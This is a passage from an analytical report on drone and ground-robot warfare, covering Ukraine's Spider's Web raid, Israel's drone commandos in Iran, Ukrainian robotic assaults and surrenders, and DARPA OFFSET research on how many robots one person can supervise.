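The SBU's claim to have destroyed a third of Russia's strategic aviation is much harder to defend. Janes listed 129 bombers before the raid. The 41 aircraft on the SBU's list would equal 32 per cent of that number, but they include radar aircraft, a transport and a tanker. The 11 bombers that Janes counts as destroyed are 8.5 per cent of the fleet. Adding every damaged or possibly damaged bomber brings the share to 15 per cent.

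The A-50s are flying radars that find air defences and direct Russian fighters and missile strikes, so losing even one would leave Russia with a noticeably poorer picture of the air war. Forces News' *Op Spiderweb* calls two of them a "bonus target", although the planners presumably meant to attack them, since Ivanovo, one of the four bases, is the A-50's main base. Videos show drones reaching the aircraft, but *Russian Strategic Forces Suffer Twin Setbacks* (Liang, 2025) places all the confirmed wrecks at Belaya and Olenya, so Ukraine's success against the A-50s remains unproven.

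### Who or what flew the drones

Maliuk's description leaves little for software to decide. He said the operators gathered at a control post at five in the morning and handed in their phones. Each then received a specific aircraft to attack, a model of the terrain and a route. Forces News, summarising a Wall Street Journal investigation, adds that the pilots had trained for months and learned their targets only at the last minute. UNN's *The most audacious operation of modern warfare*, also drawing on that investigation, says they guided the drones to the aircraft from Kyiv over the mobile phone network. Much of this account probably comes from the SBU, but it is consistent with the control footage the agency released. Janes identified an autopilot program in the footage that can fly a drone along preset points, and judged that operators "likely assumed manual control" near the targets.

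The SBU has also said that some drones lost their signal and switched to a preplanned route using artificial intelligence, and that the warhead went off automatically on contact with a specific target. This is the closest to an official claim that software took over, and many retellings go further. Following a stored route is navigation, which a Shahed does without artificial intelligence, and a warhead needs only a fuse to explode on contact. Chatham House's *Ukraine’s Operation Spider’s Web is a game-changer for modern drone warfare* (2025) likewise describes an autopilot that kept drones on their paths when pilots briefly lost signal.

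The sources mainly disagree about the last stretch of the flight, from the end of the route to the aircraft. Scientific American describes the drone comparing its live camera picture with a stored target and then striking at full power. CSIS thinks that Ukraine probably trained recognition software on old Soviet bombers in its museums, and that the software may have helped pilots hit weak points, but it finds "no public confirmation" that any drone attacked autonomously. Grey Dynamics, a private intelligence firm, goes further in *Operation Spiderweb*, inferring from one drone's movements on video that onboard software was "highly likely" to be making decisions. This is weak evidence, because an autopilot also steadies a drone that a person is steering, so the movements can't show whether a person or software chose the course.

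Pilots probably flew most of the drones to aircraft that commanders had assigned to them, while an autopilot kept the drones stable. Some drones probably flew part of the route without a pilot's control. A few may also have completed the attack without it, but the SBU has not published a number, and it could be zero.

A drone that finished its attack without an operator would have selected its own target only if it could switch to a similar-looking bomber when its assigned aircraft was gone or already burning. In the version Janes quotes, the SBU refers to a "specifically designated target", which suggests, but does not prove, that the drones could not switch.

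### Israel's teams inside Iran

Israel used people on the ground in its raid. Ten current and former Israeli intelligence officials told ProPublica that the Mossad, Israel's foreign intelligence service, had recruited roughly 70 commandos from Iran and neighbouring countries, who trained for about five months. At 3 a.m. on 13 June, the commandos opened fire with drones and missiles on air-defence batteries and ballistic missile launchers. A second group attacked the next day. The Israeli air force had supplied the list of batteries, and planners in contact with the teams could change the plan during the attack.

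One senior official claimed that the teams destroyed "one hundred percent" of the batteries assigned to them, while Iranian media reported that the infiltrators missed their targets and fled without their equipment. Both claims are difficult to check. *Israeli Commandos Attacked Iranian Air Defenses With Drones From Inside The Country* (Newdick, 2025) traces the first reports to one unnamed security source, but also describes video that appears to show commandos operating guided missiles in Iran. Israel's air force said at the time that it had itself destroyed dozens of radars and launchers, so a picture of a wrecked launcher does not show whether a drone, a commando's missile or a jet destroyed it.

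Iranian officials have confirmed part of the story. In Euronews' *Israel's spy agency used AI and smuggled-in drones to prepare attack* (2025), Iran's police chief says that the authorities found several vehicles carrying small drones and that "traitors" were using them to engage the air defences. The speaker of parliament acknowledged that many of the attacks came from inside the country, according to The New Arab's *How Mossad’s network of agents helped Israel strike inside Iran* (2025). Blaming traitors may have been less embarrassing than admitting that the air defences had failed, but the two governments agree that attackers used drones from within Iran. Reports of a permanent drone base near Tehran are more doubtful, and CEPA, a Washington policy institute, calls them unconfirmed.

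It is much harder to say how far the drones helped. The officials who spoke to ProPublica call the commandos pivotal to Israel losing no crewed aircraft in the 12 days of fighting, but the commandos' contribution can't be separated from that of the jets and earlier air strikes. The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Rising Lion's Air Offensive* (2026) estimates that some 200 fighter jets used more than 330 weapons against over 100 targets in the opening attacks, and Israeli air strikes in 2024 had already destroyed much of Iran's air defence.

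It is also unclear how much covert attacks delayed Iran's missile retaliation. Israeli analysts believe Iran held back after a commando attack on one launcher because it feared attackers inside the country would hit the others. The Institute for the Study of War (2025) also judged that covert strikes "likely hampered" the immediate response. But the opening air strikes killed the commander of the Revolutionary Guards' aerospace force and the heads of its missile and drone commands, and their deaths alone could have caused a delay. Iran still launched about 200 missiles in four barrages between Friday evening and early Saturday, according to Ynetnews' *In suitcases and trucks*.

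Israel used artificial intelligence at an earlier stage of this operation. An intelligence officer told the Associated Press, in a report carried by Euronews, that it helped staff sift large amounts of data when they were choosing people and sites to attack. We can't infer from this how a drone found its launcher on the night. Newdick identifies the missiles in the video as Spikes, which an operator can either steer or leave to home in unaided. The public accounts don't establish which the teams did.

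### Drones as raiding forces

Special forces have long relied on relative superiority, a brief, decisive advantage that a small unit gains over a larger, well-defended enemy. CSIS's *Ungentlemanly Robots* applies this idea to Israel's operation. The advantage comes largely from surprise and from starting close to the target. Russia had treated Olenya's distance from Ukraine as protection. Iranian officials apparently assumed that Israel would not attack while Iran was negotiating with the United States, and a sixth round of talks was due that Sunday.

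Drones can reduce the number of people at risk, but how much depends on the operation. Ukraine had no agents left in Russia when the drones took off, but it had used Russian drivers who had not agreed to take part. Israel's recruits were in Iran throughout the operation, and Iran executes people it catches spying for foreign countries.

Small drones cannot replace commandos in some raids, such as the one Israel planned on Fordo, an Iranian uranium enrichment plant inside a mountain. Commandos were to storm the plant, blow up the centrifuges and carry off the enriched uranium. The Mossad's director, David Barnea, thought this far too risky because Iran might kill the soldiers or take them hostage, and Israel came to rely on American bombers instead. Drones would have avoided the danger to soldiers, but they could not have brought out the uranium. People can carry out heavy material, as in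 2018, when operatives whom Israel had trained broke into a Tehran warehouse and removed more than 1,000 pounds of documents and disks about Iran's nuclear programme. Commandos can also take prisoners, whereas a soldier who wants to surrender to an attack drone depends on a distant pilot noticing and being willing to turn the drone away.

Drone raids are also hard to sustain. Ukraine's drones destroyed themselves in attacking, and CSIS reports that the lorries exploded after the launch. Ukraine therefore could not strike again at the eight aircraft that Janes lists as only possibly damaged. A pilot can reassess the target or break off while the link and battery last, but sees only what is in front of the camera. Israel could follow up its raid because its jets kept attacking for 12 days. But in Ynetnews' *'We removed the missile threat' yet Operation Rising Lion fell short*, published after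 the fighting resumed in 2026, Israeli air force officials concede that Iran had recovered its prewar position within six months.

### Preparation, suspicion and escalation

The drones in Spider's Web cost $600 to $1,000 each, according to CSIS, so almost any state or militant group could buy them. Few could run the network that delivered them, although Horowitz argues in *Ukraine’s Operation Spider’s Web Shows Future of Drone Warfare* that almost any could now carry out such low-cost precision strikes. Ukraine needed 18 months to prepare its raid, and a former intelligence officer told the Associated Press that the Mossad and the Israeli military had prepared theirs in Iran for at least three years.

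The network came close to failing several times. Forces News describes a driver who found the drones when a cabin roof shifted and believed an explanation that they were for watching wildlife. Another driver died when a fire and explosion destroyed his cabin, possibly the same accident that saved Ukrainka. In UNN's *Those Who Work in the Shadows*, Maliuk says drivers who drank through the spring holidays delayed the operation by about a month. Horowitz's warning is therefore more convincing for a single target than for four airbases at once.

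It is hard to surprise the same country twice. Newdick doubted that Israel could soon repeat its raid, because Iran would be searching for other cells. UNITED24 Media's *Ukraine’s Strikes Put Russia’s Strategic Bomber Fleet on the Run* reports that Russia moved its bombers after Spider's Web and later strikes. The publicity around Ukraine's raid did not protect Iran, but Iran had less than two weeks to learn from it, and Israel had been preparing for years.

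Such raids can also put civilians at risk afterwards. After the attack, Iranian intelligence services warned the public to look out for drones launched from pickup trucks and other vehicles. Guards at an airbase now have a reason to suspect any lorry that stops nearby, though nearly all of them will be carrying ordinary freight. The duty of distinction still requires guards to judge each lorry individually. A nervous guard may attack a civilian lorry by mistake, and so may a weapon set to attack every vehicle of a type that once carried drones.

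The most serious risk is nuclear escalation. The Tu-95MS launches conventional cruise missiles at Ukrainian cities, so Ukraine had a sound conventional reason to attack it. But the aircraft is also built to carry nuclear weapons, and Liang notes that it counted under New START, the treaty that limited American and Russian strategic forces. Russian leaders therefore had to judge whether the loss of nuclear bombers was a side effect or the purpose. The SBU later made it harder to believe that the loss was a side effect when it boasted, in its *Anniversary of the "Spider’s Web" special operation*, of having destroyed part of Russia's "nuclear triad" of land-based missiles, submarines and bombers.

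Mistaken blame could have increased the danger. The German Marshall Fund's *Caught in the Spider's Web* describes Russian military bloggers who blamed British intelligence for the raid and were certain that President Trump had known about it. According to media reports, Ukraine did not tell his administration in advance. If Russia's leaders had shared the bloggers' view, they would have believed that a nuclear power was attacking their nuclear forces.

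Russia responded with conventional weapons, launching hundreds of drones and dozens of missiles at Ukraine within days and killing at least three people in Kyiv. By then Ukraine had also attacked the Kerch Bridge to Crimea, so it is unclear how much of the Russian response was retaliation for the bombers. Russia still had most of its bombers, and the raid had not touched its land-based missiles or submarines. Its restraint in June 2025 is therefore a poor guide to how it, or any other nuclear power, would respond to heavier losses. General David Allvin, then chief of staff of the US Air Force, said the day after the raid that Americans might ask what they would do if a country attacked them in the same way.

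### Coordination without autonomy

Spider's Web shows that people can coordinate more than 100 weapons across several time zones without the drones exchanging any data. Planners chose the hour and assigned the target aircraft, and pilots flew the drones to them. By Maliuk's account, people decided on each target twice, first when commanders assigned it and again when the pilot saw it on camera and continued. Oktenli, in the Lieber Institute commentary, calls the raid a feat of coordination rather than machine autonomy, and the evidence largely supports him. People also seem to have timed Israel's raid, though much less is known about how its drones reached their targets.

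The drones' video and the pilots' commands travelled over Russian mobile networks, which Russia could have cut off. CSIS recommends that defenders prepare to deny attackers the use of such networks, though doing so would also cut off the phones of everyone living near the base. If defenders do it anyway, they will push attackers towards onboard software, as jamming already does.

The raids provide almost no evidence of how well such software would choose targets. The SBU released videos of successful strikes but no record of all 117 flights. Janes could link the attack to certain or possible damage on only 22 aircraft. The remaining drones may have missed, never arrived, or hit an aircraft that another drone had already struck. To estimate the software's error rate, an analyst would need to know which drones lost their link, which targets commanders had assigned to them, and what they then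 hit.

Even a complete record would describe an unusually easy test for the software, because a Tu-95 is a very large aircraft, military by nature, and these were parked in the open on known airbases. Software that can recognise a Tu-95 in those conditions might still mistake a bus for an army lorry.

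## Taking and holding ground with remotely controlled robots in Ukraine

A raid can use drones that destroy themselves when they strike, as those in Spider's Web did, but infantry usually have to stay where they arrive. A force denies ground by making it too dangerous for the enemy to cross, which it can do from a distance. It takes ground by driving out or capturing the defenders and occupying their position. To hold that position, it must stay there, keep itself supplied and beat off counterattacks. Ukrainian units have tried to use ground robots for all of these tasks, but in reports of the results, "hold" often means only denying ground and "capture" often means only removing the defenders.

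### The surrender of summer 2025

Ukrainian infantry lost soldiers in two failed assaults on a Russian position in the Kharkiv region. In the summer of 2025, the 3rd Assault Brigade sent four remotely driven robots instead, each a small cart carrying 30 kilograms of explosives. The Straits Times' *Ukraine launches 100 attacks with robots on front, military unit tells AFP* quotes the account the brigade released the following April. The first robot blew up the entrance, and the Russians took cover inside. The second drove up to the bunker and stopped. The remaining Russians then wrote on a piece of cardboard that they were surrendering.

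Deccan Herald adds details from video of the attack and from Mykola Zinkevych, who commanded it and had previously stormed trenches himself. An aerial drone dropped a bomb to help clear the way. One robot blew itself up while the others held back and watched the position. Two Russian soldiers came out and walked to the Ukrainian lines as prisoners.

The cardboard sign appears in both versions, but the position is a bunker in one and a trench in the other. Almost all the evidence comes from the unit that made the attack, though the video is good evidence of the surrender itself. Neither version includes the number of defenders or operators, or how far the earlier infantry assaults had weakened the position.

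It is also unclear who occupied the position afterwards. Deccan Herald notes that when unmanned systems clear a trench, soldiers must move in to hold it, or at least to change batteries. The robots removed the defenders without Ukrainian infantry fighting for the position, but taking it also requires occupying it.

### A machine gun at a crossroads for 45 days

The brigade's NC-13 company, which Zinkevych commands, also operated the robot that reportedly held a position for 45 days. Euromaidan Press' *Ukrainian combat robot equipped with Browning 12.7 mm heavy machine gun* reported the deployment on 20 November 2025, citing an interview Zinkevych gave to the robot's manufacturer, DevDroid. The robot, a tracked Droid TW 12.7, had a heavy machine gun and 300 rounds. In December the 3rd Army Corps, to which the brigade belongs, released a video about the deployment. According to ArmyInform's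 *Our terminator* (2025), the video claimed that the robot had suppressed every Russian attempt to break through and that no Ukrainian had died.

According to a corps spokesperson cited in Washington Technology's *A Ukrainian ground robot defended a position from Russian assault* (2026), aerial drones watched the area continuously and reported any movement. Once they had confirmed a threat, the robot's operator, some 10 kilometres away, received a signal and opened fire.

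The spokesperson placed the operation in the summer of 2025, while Business Insider's *A Ukrainian unit told us how its lone gun-toting robot fought off* places it in December. December is impossible if the commander had already described the mission by 20 November. Summer is also hard to reconcile with Business Insider's report that NC-13 was only created in September, so early autumn fits best.

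There is more reason to doubt the word "held". The robot drove forward each day to watch and fire, then withdrew each evening to a covered location, according to Defence Leaders' *Ukrainian Combat Robot Holds Frontline Position for Six Weeks*. Zinkevych told Business Insider that it served at several positions, wherever a local command post requested it. It also left every two days for maintenance, or about 22 times over 45 days. Each visit took four hours at first, and two after the company bought extra batteries.

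The robot was at the crossroads for only part of the 45 days. While there, it denied the crossroads to the Russians with the help of drones that could see much further than it could. It is unclear from the accounts what kept the Russians away at night. The accounts also include neither the number of Russian attacks nor a Russian version of events, so it is hard to tell a determined assault from an occasional probe. The robot may well have spared an infantry team weeks of danger, but the Russians may have stayed out either because the defence was strong or because they made little effort.

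### President Zelensky's announcement of April 2026

On 13 April 2026 President Volodymyr Zelensky told Ukraine's arms makers that unmanned platforms alone had taken an enemy position for the first time in the war. He said that the occupiers had surrendered and that Ukraine had used no infantry and suffered no losses. The Debrief's *Ukraine Says It Captured a Russian Position Using Only Unmanned Systems* (2026) quotes his remarks, which give no date or place for the capture. It warned that nobody had fully verified the claim and that "captured" might have several tactical meanings. The Decoder's *Ukraine captures a Russian position using only drones and ground robots* (2026) also reported the capture as news.

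Two days later the brigade stated that this first operation took place in the summer of 2025. Deccan Herald also connects the president's words to the Kharkiv assault, and the details match. Zelensky was almost certainly describing the surrender to the four explosive robots, so treating his announcement as a second robotic capture would count the same trench twice.

In December 2024 the Khartiia brigade of Ukraine's National Guard attacked Russian positions near Lyptsi, north of Kharkiv. Kyiv Post's *Ukraine Conducts Attack with Solely UGVs and FPV Drones* describes dozens of robotic systems, some with machine guns and others for laying or clearing mines. Whether the assault was the first of its kind depends on the definition. Major General Curtis Taylor of the US Army, quoted in The Debrief, called it the first all-robot assault but noted that soldiers had to move in "very quickly" to hold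 the ground.

404 Media's *Ukraine Says Russians Are Surrendering to Robots* summarises a Wall Street Journal report on a Khartiia assault with about 50 aerial drones, after which the people who went in to secure the position found Russian bodies. The 2025 attack could still be the first in which defenders surrendered to robots.

### The attack by 28 robots

The largest reported robotic assault failed. On 1 November 2026, a pro-Russian blogger circulated footage of Russian drones hitting Ukrainian ground robots. Four days later, according to Defence24's *28 robots for an assault?* (2026), a Russian channel counted 28 vehicles from the 3rd Army Corps near Lyman. Eighteen carried two single-shot grenade launchers each, two carried automatic grenade launchers, and eight carried explosives that would also destroy the vehicle. Russian reconnaissance spotted them, and the defenders stopped them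 with FPV drones and drones that dropped munitions.

Ukraine's command had not confirmed the action by 6 November, so Defence24 treats the number of robots and the outcome as unconfirmed. It also leaves open whether Ukrainian infantry or aerial drones took part. Axe is more confident in *Ukraine just sent 28 armed robots at Russian lines with zero soldiers* (2026). The Ukrainian translation of his article, *Роботи замість піхоти* (2026), calls it the largest confirmed attack of its kind and attributes it to the 3rd Assault Brigade. He places it near the village of Druzheliubivka on or shortly before 30 October, whereas a Ukrainian website cited by Defence24 gives 28 October.

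The Russian video is an edited selection of hits. It supports the claim that drones destroyed many of the robots, but Axe acknowledges it does not show whether any robot got close enough to attack. Neither account gives the number of operators or their location. Ukraine did not report the attack's aim, so it is only an inference that the robots were meant to take the position rather than damage it or draw fire.

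Axe expects later attacks to do better, partly because the robots are cheap. Washington Technology puts the price of a ground robot at $10,000 to $30,000, so 28 would cost $280,000 to $840,000, roughly the price of one short-range air-defence missile. Axe also points to Operation Vivaldi, an offensive in which the same corps used explosive robots and had heavy drones carry armed robots over the front line. The corps commander, Andrii Biletskyi, claimed it regained 277 square kilometres. The claimed gain is better evidence that robots can help an army take ground than an attack on any single trench, but it does not separate the robots' contribution from that of aerial drones, electronic warfare and soldiers.

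### Who watches, who drives and who fires

A ground robot's camera sits low, so a bush or a shallow ditch can hide a soldier from its operator. A drone overhead can see both the soldier and the route ahead, but a ground robot can carry far heavier explosives and hold a machine gun more steadily. So in most of these operations, aerial drones find the target, a ground robot brings the weapon, and an operator somewhere safer decides when to use it.

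In late February 2026, Khartiia used remotely controlled robots to attack a school in Kupiansk where Russian troops had covered the windows with nets to stop aerial drones. Lieutenant Andrii Kopach, who planned the attack, told reporters quoted by Deccan Herald that the drivers and pilots worked from a city far from the front, with relays carrying their video and commands. One robot fired rockets to force the Russians away from the windows, and two others then exploded in or beside the building, which collapsed with at least nine soldiers inside. Kopach did not claim that the robots occupied the position.

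In July 2026 Ukraine's 33rd Assault Regiment published video of an attack with machine-gun robots. Antena 3's *Roboți ucraineni trag cu mitraliere grele asupra militarilor ruși* reports that aerial drones scouted for the robots and directed their fire, and that the unit said all its robots returned to base. This attack was also a raid, since the robots did not stay to hold ground.

Jamming can disrupt the satellite, direct radio and relayed links to a ground robot. A fibre-optic cable avoids jamming, but Axe notes that it often catches on trees and stones and breaks. Ukrainian units therefore fit several control systems to one robot. If they all fail, the operator may be unable to aim the robot's machine gun even though the gun still works.

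Developers have begun to automate the driving. In late August 2026, the Achilles brigade and the manufacturer Tencore tested software on TerMIT robots during a combat mission planned to last 17 hours. Новинарня's *Бійці "Ахіллеса" випробували в бою наземні роботи зі штучним інтелектом* (2026) reports that the system can detect obstacles and judge whether a route is passable. Khartiia announced a similar trial, in which a robot covered nearly 20 kilometres along a set route without an operator. Soldiers had scanned the route with a laser to build a three-dimensional model, according to UA.News' *Україна вперше провела бойову місію наземного робота зі штучним інтелектом* (2026). Tencore and Khartiia each claim a world first, but software did not choose targets in either trial.

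Some robots have software that helps with targeting. The Lowy Institute, an Australian policy institute, describes a DevDroid system that uses several cameras to help operators detect people at longer range. Operators may then look most closely at the parts of the image the software marks. The corps officials quoted by Washington Technology insist that soldiers will stay in control of the robots. They have a reason to say so, but the accounts of the four episodes contain no sign of a robot firing by itself.

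### Thousands of supply runs and far fewer attacks

Ukraine's ground robots completed 2,931 missions in November 2025, according to *Ukraine’s Robot Army Is Now Running 7,000 Missions a Month* (Kabachynskyi, 2026). *Robots at work* (Ministry of Defence of Ukraine, 2026) gives monthly totals of 7,511 for January and 25,143 for August. *ВСУ впервые провели более 30 тысяч миссий с помощью НРК* (Слово и дело, 2026) reports 31,398 for October, based on later ministry figures.

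The ministry's monthly series covers supply and evacuation missions, not combat, and lists 9,072 for March. Deccan Herald is probably mistaken in attributing more than 9,000 missions that month to robots with explosives, guns or rockets. Most of the missions must be supply runs, because UA.News reports that ground robots carry out no more than 0.3 per cent of all medical evacuations.

Figures on combat use are less complete. *Ukraine's Ground Robots and the Economics of Survival* (Bidochko, 2026) reports that combat accounts for only 2 per cent of ground-robot tasks in the 3rd Assault Brigade, which has publicised robotic attacks more than most. An NC-13 source claimed more than 100 attacks by April 2026. UNITED24 Media's *Ukraine's Ground Robots Just Passed 25,000 Missions a Month*, published that September, puts assaults by robots with gun turrets in the "dozens". The two sources may be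 counting different things. *Ukraine's Tencore says UGVs used in "small numbers" in combat roles* (Rozouvan, 2026) quotes a Tencore co-founder as saying that very few of the company's robots fight but that combat missions were growing every month.

Supply missions did increase, but the totals may exaggerate how quickly each unit came to rely on robots. UATV (2026) reports that the number of units recording missions rose from 117 to 230 in about five months. If that period was roughly January to May, missions per unit hardly changed, from 64 in January to 61 in May. The extra missions would then have come from additional units that had either just received robots or just begun to report.

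Units also have an incentive to record their work. The Kyiv Independent's *Ukraine's ground drones complete over 30,000 missions in record month* (2026) reports that each successful mission earns a unit points it can use to buy equipment. The system verifies the missions, so there is no reason to suspect units of inventing them, but a count of successes leaves out the robots that set out and never arrived. Zelensky treated some 22,000 missions as lives saved 22,000 times. Many of those missions spared a soldier a dangerous journey, but most such journeys would not have killed him.

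### Whether robots can replace infantry

Biletskyi wants unmanned systems to replace about a third of his corps' front-line troops by the end of 2026, according to Mint's *Unmanned frontline* (2026). He has said the share could eventually reach 80 per cent. Ukraine badly needs this to work because it is short of infantry. His argument is strongest for transport. The Lowy Institute reports that one brigade moved more than 200 tonnes by robot in a month, the equivalent of 10,000 soldiers' loads of 20 kilograms each. Without the robots, soldiers would have made those trips on foot under Russian drones.

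Replacing a soldier in a trench with a robot is harder. Deccan Herald reports that most ground robots last about 24 hours before the battery dies or the enemy finds and destroys them. The corps officials said there is never enough battery charge or ammunition. The Droid TW 12.7 carries 300 rounds, enough for less than a minute of continuous fire, so its operator has to fire in short bursts and withdraw it to reload. An infantry team also runs out of ammunition, but one of its soldiers can fetch more, clear a jammed gun or change a battery.

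Ground robots also move slowly. In March 2026 a robot near Pokrovsk travelled about 12 kilometres each way to fetch a wounded soldier. The mission took 12 hours, or around two kilometres an hour if that includes the return. An FPV drone hit the robot and it briefly lost contact, but the soldier survived. In another rescue that Bidochko describes, six robots were destroyed before the seventh brought a trapped soldier back. Saving him was worth the loss of six robots, and it would have been unacceptable to risk six rescue teams on the same route. But a unit that needs ammunition the same night cannot wait for repeated attempts.

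Aerial drones are the main danger to ground robots. Ukraine's Defence Ministry claims that its drones destroyed or disabled 4,073 Russian ground robots in 2026, as LB.ua's *Сили оборони уразили понад 4000 ворожих НРК від початку року* (2026) reported in November. The ministry says it has video of every hit. The total doesn't give a loss rate without the number of robots Russia sent. Ukrainian robots cross the same kind of ground, and one Ukrainian officer told the Lowy Institute that in some conditions only one robot in five arrives.

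Even a robot that reaches its position cannot do much of what infantry do. The Atlantic Council's *Ukraine’s robot army will be crucial in 2026* (2026) gives the example of small Russian groups that slip past Ukrainian positions into a town. Soldiers have to clear the buildings and stay in them. A wheeled robot may not get up the stairs, and even if it does, its operator can't use it to question a resident in the cellar or move a barricade.

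Robots also need people to fly the observation drones, drive the robot, maintain its radio links and service it every couple of days. Business Insider reports that the crew servicing the 45-day robot sheltered about four kilometres from the line of contact, which is much safer than the crossroads but still within reach of many drones. Corps officials say ground-robot operators need more training than people assume, because obstacles make planning harder than for an aircraft. How many soldiers the army saves will depend partly on whether one person can eventually handle several robots. For now, robots do much of the carrying and some of the shooting, but people still have to occupy the ground.

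### Surrendering to a robot

The two Russians who surrendered in the Kharkiv assault made their surrender easy to recognise. After a robot full of explosives stopped at the entrance, they held up a written message that someone could read through a camera. The operator only had to refrain from detonating the robot. The other robots kept watch while the men came out and walked to Ukrainian soldiers, who could search them and give them medical care.

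In another case, in January 2026, three Russians surrendered to a ground robot near Lyman, according to the Lowy Institute. The institute calls this probably the first recorded surrender to a remotely piloted ground vehicle, but the Kharkiv assault came earlier if the brigade's date is right. Zinkevych said the military had at first kept the Kharkiv operation secret, which would explain the confusion over which came first. Ukraine's then defence minister claimed that unmanned systems of all kinds had led more than 100 Russians to surrender that winter.

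After the school in Kupiansk collapsed, one Russian crawled out, and an aerial drone killed him. It is unclear from Kopach's account whether he was armed, badly wounded or trying to surrender, and the lawfulness of the attack depends on those facts. In the July attack, Russians reported over the radio that a machine gun was firing at them, apparently without realising that it was on a robot. A soldier in that position may not know where to show his hands, and nobody will see him raise them if the video link fails at that moment.

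A machine without an operator would have to recognise surrender in whatever form it came. Raised hands and a white cloth are the obvious signs, but a programmer might not think of a sheet of cardboard with handwriting on it. Some wounded soldiers cannot raise their hands. One man in a trench may give up while the man beside him keeps firing, and a soldier who drops his rifle to run faster has not surrendered. After recognising a surrender, the machine would have to hold its fire for as long as the surrender lasted and make clear to the soldier what to do next.

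A robot can hold its fire longer than an infantryman can, because a false surrender endangers a vehicle instead of a life. A designer could therefore make the weapon stop at any gesture that might be surrender. But Russian soldiers would soon learn that waving a cloth stops the robot, and some would feign surrender to attack, although the law forbids it. Commanders would then want the software to require clearer signs, and each increase in that threshold would make the robot more likely to kill someone who was really surrendering.

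## How many drones one person can supervise

Ukraine's ground robots would free many more soldiers if one person could run several at once. DARPA (2016), the Pentagon's research agency, thought the main obstacle was managing large groups of robots, since the robots themselves were already becoming cheap and capable. According to DARPA's *OFFSET*, the agency created the OFFSET (OFFensive Swarm-Enabled Tactics) program so that small infantry units in towns could direct upwards of 250 small aircraft and ground robots.

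Older research suggested that one person would struggle to supervise many robots. Julie Adams, a roboticist at Oregon State University who worked on OFFSET, told IEEE Spectrum that in earlier experiments people's workload rose with the number of ground robots, and overall performance often fell. RUSI's *The UK's Defence Investment Plan Has a Lethal Drone Swarm Vision* (2026), a commentary from a British defence institute, cites a 2007 prediction that one person could reliably control no more than five vehicles, even with perfect autonomy.

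### OFFSET's exercises

*Fort Campbell hosts final field experiment for large-scale drone program* (Steinquest, 2021) quotes the programme's manager, Timothy Chung, who did not want 100 to 250 soldiers running around with joysticks. He pictured two people, "a single operator working alongside a swarm commander".

Northrop Grumman and Raytheon BBN each led a team that built a swarm and took it to military training towns. DARPA's *OFFSET Swarms Take Flight in Final Field Experiment* (2021) counts six exercises, although Brown and Adams (2023), in *Congestion Analysis for the DARPA OFFSET CCAST Swarm*, write that the fifth was cancelled. At the last one, in November 2021 at Fort Campbell on the Kentucky–Tennessee border, the robots had to map the town, avoid simulated enemies and find a "high-value target". Together, the two teams had more than 300 robots. Raytheon's team had planned to bring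 at least 250 but brought 183, including 139 aircraft. They were small commercial machines that cost between $750 and $3,900.

Fort Campbell's head of training told Steinquest that scouting the site would normally take at least a company of soldiers, but that one soldier could do it with fully developed technology. This comparison leaves out the staff at Fort Campbell who changed the aircraft's batteries, watched for accidents and walked through the launch area with a device that "revived" robots the simulated enemy had put out of action. *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* (2023) describes how an OFFSET team divided its people into five roles, including a swarm commander who set objectives, an operator who gave the robots their instructions, field support staff and an engineer for the swarm's health.

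### How the commander gave tasks

Adams, Hamell and Walker (2023), in *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?*, describe how Raytheon's team ran its swarm. The commander worked indoors, out of sight of the robots, and viewed a three-dimensional model of the town through a virtual-reality headset. The team had prepared a mission plan, which the commander started one phase at a time.

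The commander gave the swarm "tactics", such as surveying a building, instead of steering each machine. Surveying a building required four aircraft to look at the walls and a fifth to look at the roof. The commander could name individual robots or a group, or leave the choice to a program called the dispatcher, which picked suitable machines near the building. Each robot then planned its own route around obstacles and other robots. *Scale-Invariant Specifications for Human-Swarm Systems* (2022) describes another OFFSET method, in which a user draws on a touchscreen to show where the robots should gather, and the robots spread out to match the drawing. In principle, the drawing takes no longer for a hundred robots than for ten.

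DARPA made identification easy by putting up printed codes around the town to stand for civilians, enemies, explosives and so on. A robot that read a code looked up its meaning in a table, so the robots never had to tell a soldier from a civilian by appearance, and the commander didn't have to do so from live video. The team had tried video in earlier exercises and found it of little use outdoors, because the images were poor, bandwidth was limited and robots often lost contact. Inside buildings, the robots had no contact at all.

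### What broke down

The robots got in one another's way. Most were less than half a metre across, but their satellite positioning could be wrong by up to five metres, so the team spaced them five metres apart. DARPA had also deliberately kept the launch area small. Brown and Adams explain that an aircraft whose path was blocked had to hover while it looked for another route. This drained its battery, which lasted only 10 to 20 minutes, and aircraft returning with low batteries added to the crowding over the launch area.

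Communication was a worse problem. The robots needed a clear line of sight to a mobile-network base station, and buildings and trees blocked it. On 17 November the network failed repeatedly during the first hour and a half of a shift. When the team did launch, in gusts of about 45 kilometres an hour, some of its older drones fell from the sky. One commander recalled that the team once kept giving orders while the reported positions were at least half a minute out of date.

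The dispatcher could also create a hazard because it didn't distinguish real robots from the simulated ones the team had added to enlarge the swarm. One commander therefore had to select simulated aircraft by hand, knowing that a mistake could launch a real one near the safety crew.

### The workload study

Adams and colleagues measured the workload of two commanders over 12 shifts at the final exercise. Four of the shifts took place in a hotel conference room with only simulated robots because it was raining. Each commander wore a chest strap that recorded heart rate, breathing and posture, and a microphone recorded their speech. Software turned these measurements into a workload score every five seconds. A score of 60 or more counted as overload, and 25 or less as underload.

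The commanders were overloaded in 377 of 12,181 usable estimates, or 3.1 per cent (the study gives 3.2). They were never underloaded, and their average workload score was about 47. Adams and colleagues conclude that one person can supervise a swarm of 100 mixed robots on a realistic mission.

The commander was overloaded more often than average in the busiest periods, but the number of robots was a poor guide to the load. For 35 minutes on 16 November, the team tried to keep as many robots moving as possible while distinguished visitors watched. The commander was overloaded in 16 per cent of estimates from that period, compared with 5 per cent for the rest of the shift. The longest unbroken overload lasted four minutes and 15 seconds and came the next day, when the commander was trying to send orders to 30 simulated robots through a system that kept failing.

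The commanders said the work became hard when they had to choose robots individually. One felt "red lined" whenever they couldn't trust the dispatcher to choose for them. A commander could supervise a hundred robots only because they didn't have to think about most of them, but approving attacks requires thinking about each target individually.

Several problems make the result less reliable. Both commanders had helped develop the system and had been on the project for four years. The headset left no room for an eye tracker, so the researchers never measured visual workload, which is probably a large part of the job. Instead, they used an average from a model of someone supervising a single aircraft. The noise meter malfunctioned on every shift. Stress also seems to have raised some of the scores, so the errors do not all bias the result in the same direction.

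The figure of 100 also needs qualifying, because on the visitors' day the commander sent out 74 different real robots in the first 35 minutes, and the total reached 103 only after the team added simulated ones. The largest deployment, on 18 November, had two commanders. The study didn't test whether one person could judge a hundred attacks, but it is still good evidence that a well-trained person can direct dozens of real robots, and perhaps a hundred, when software chooses the robots and their routes.

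### Newer research and use in combat

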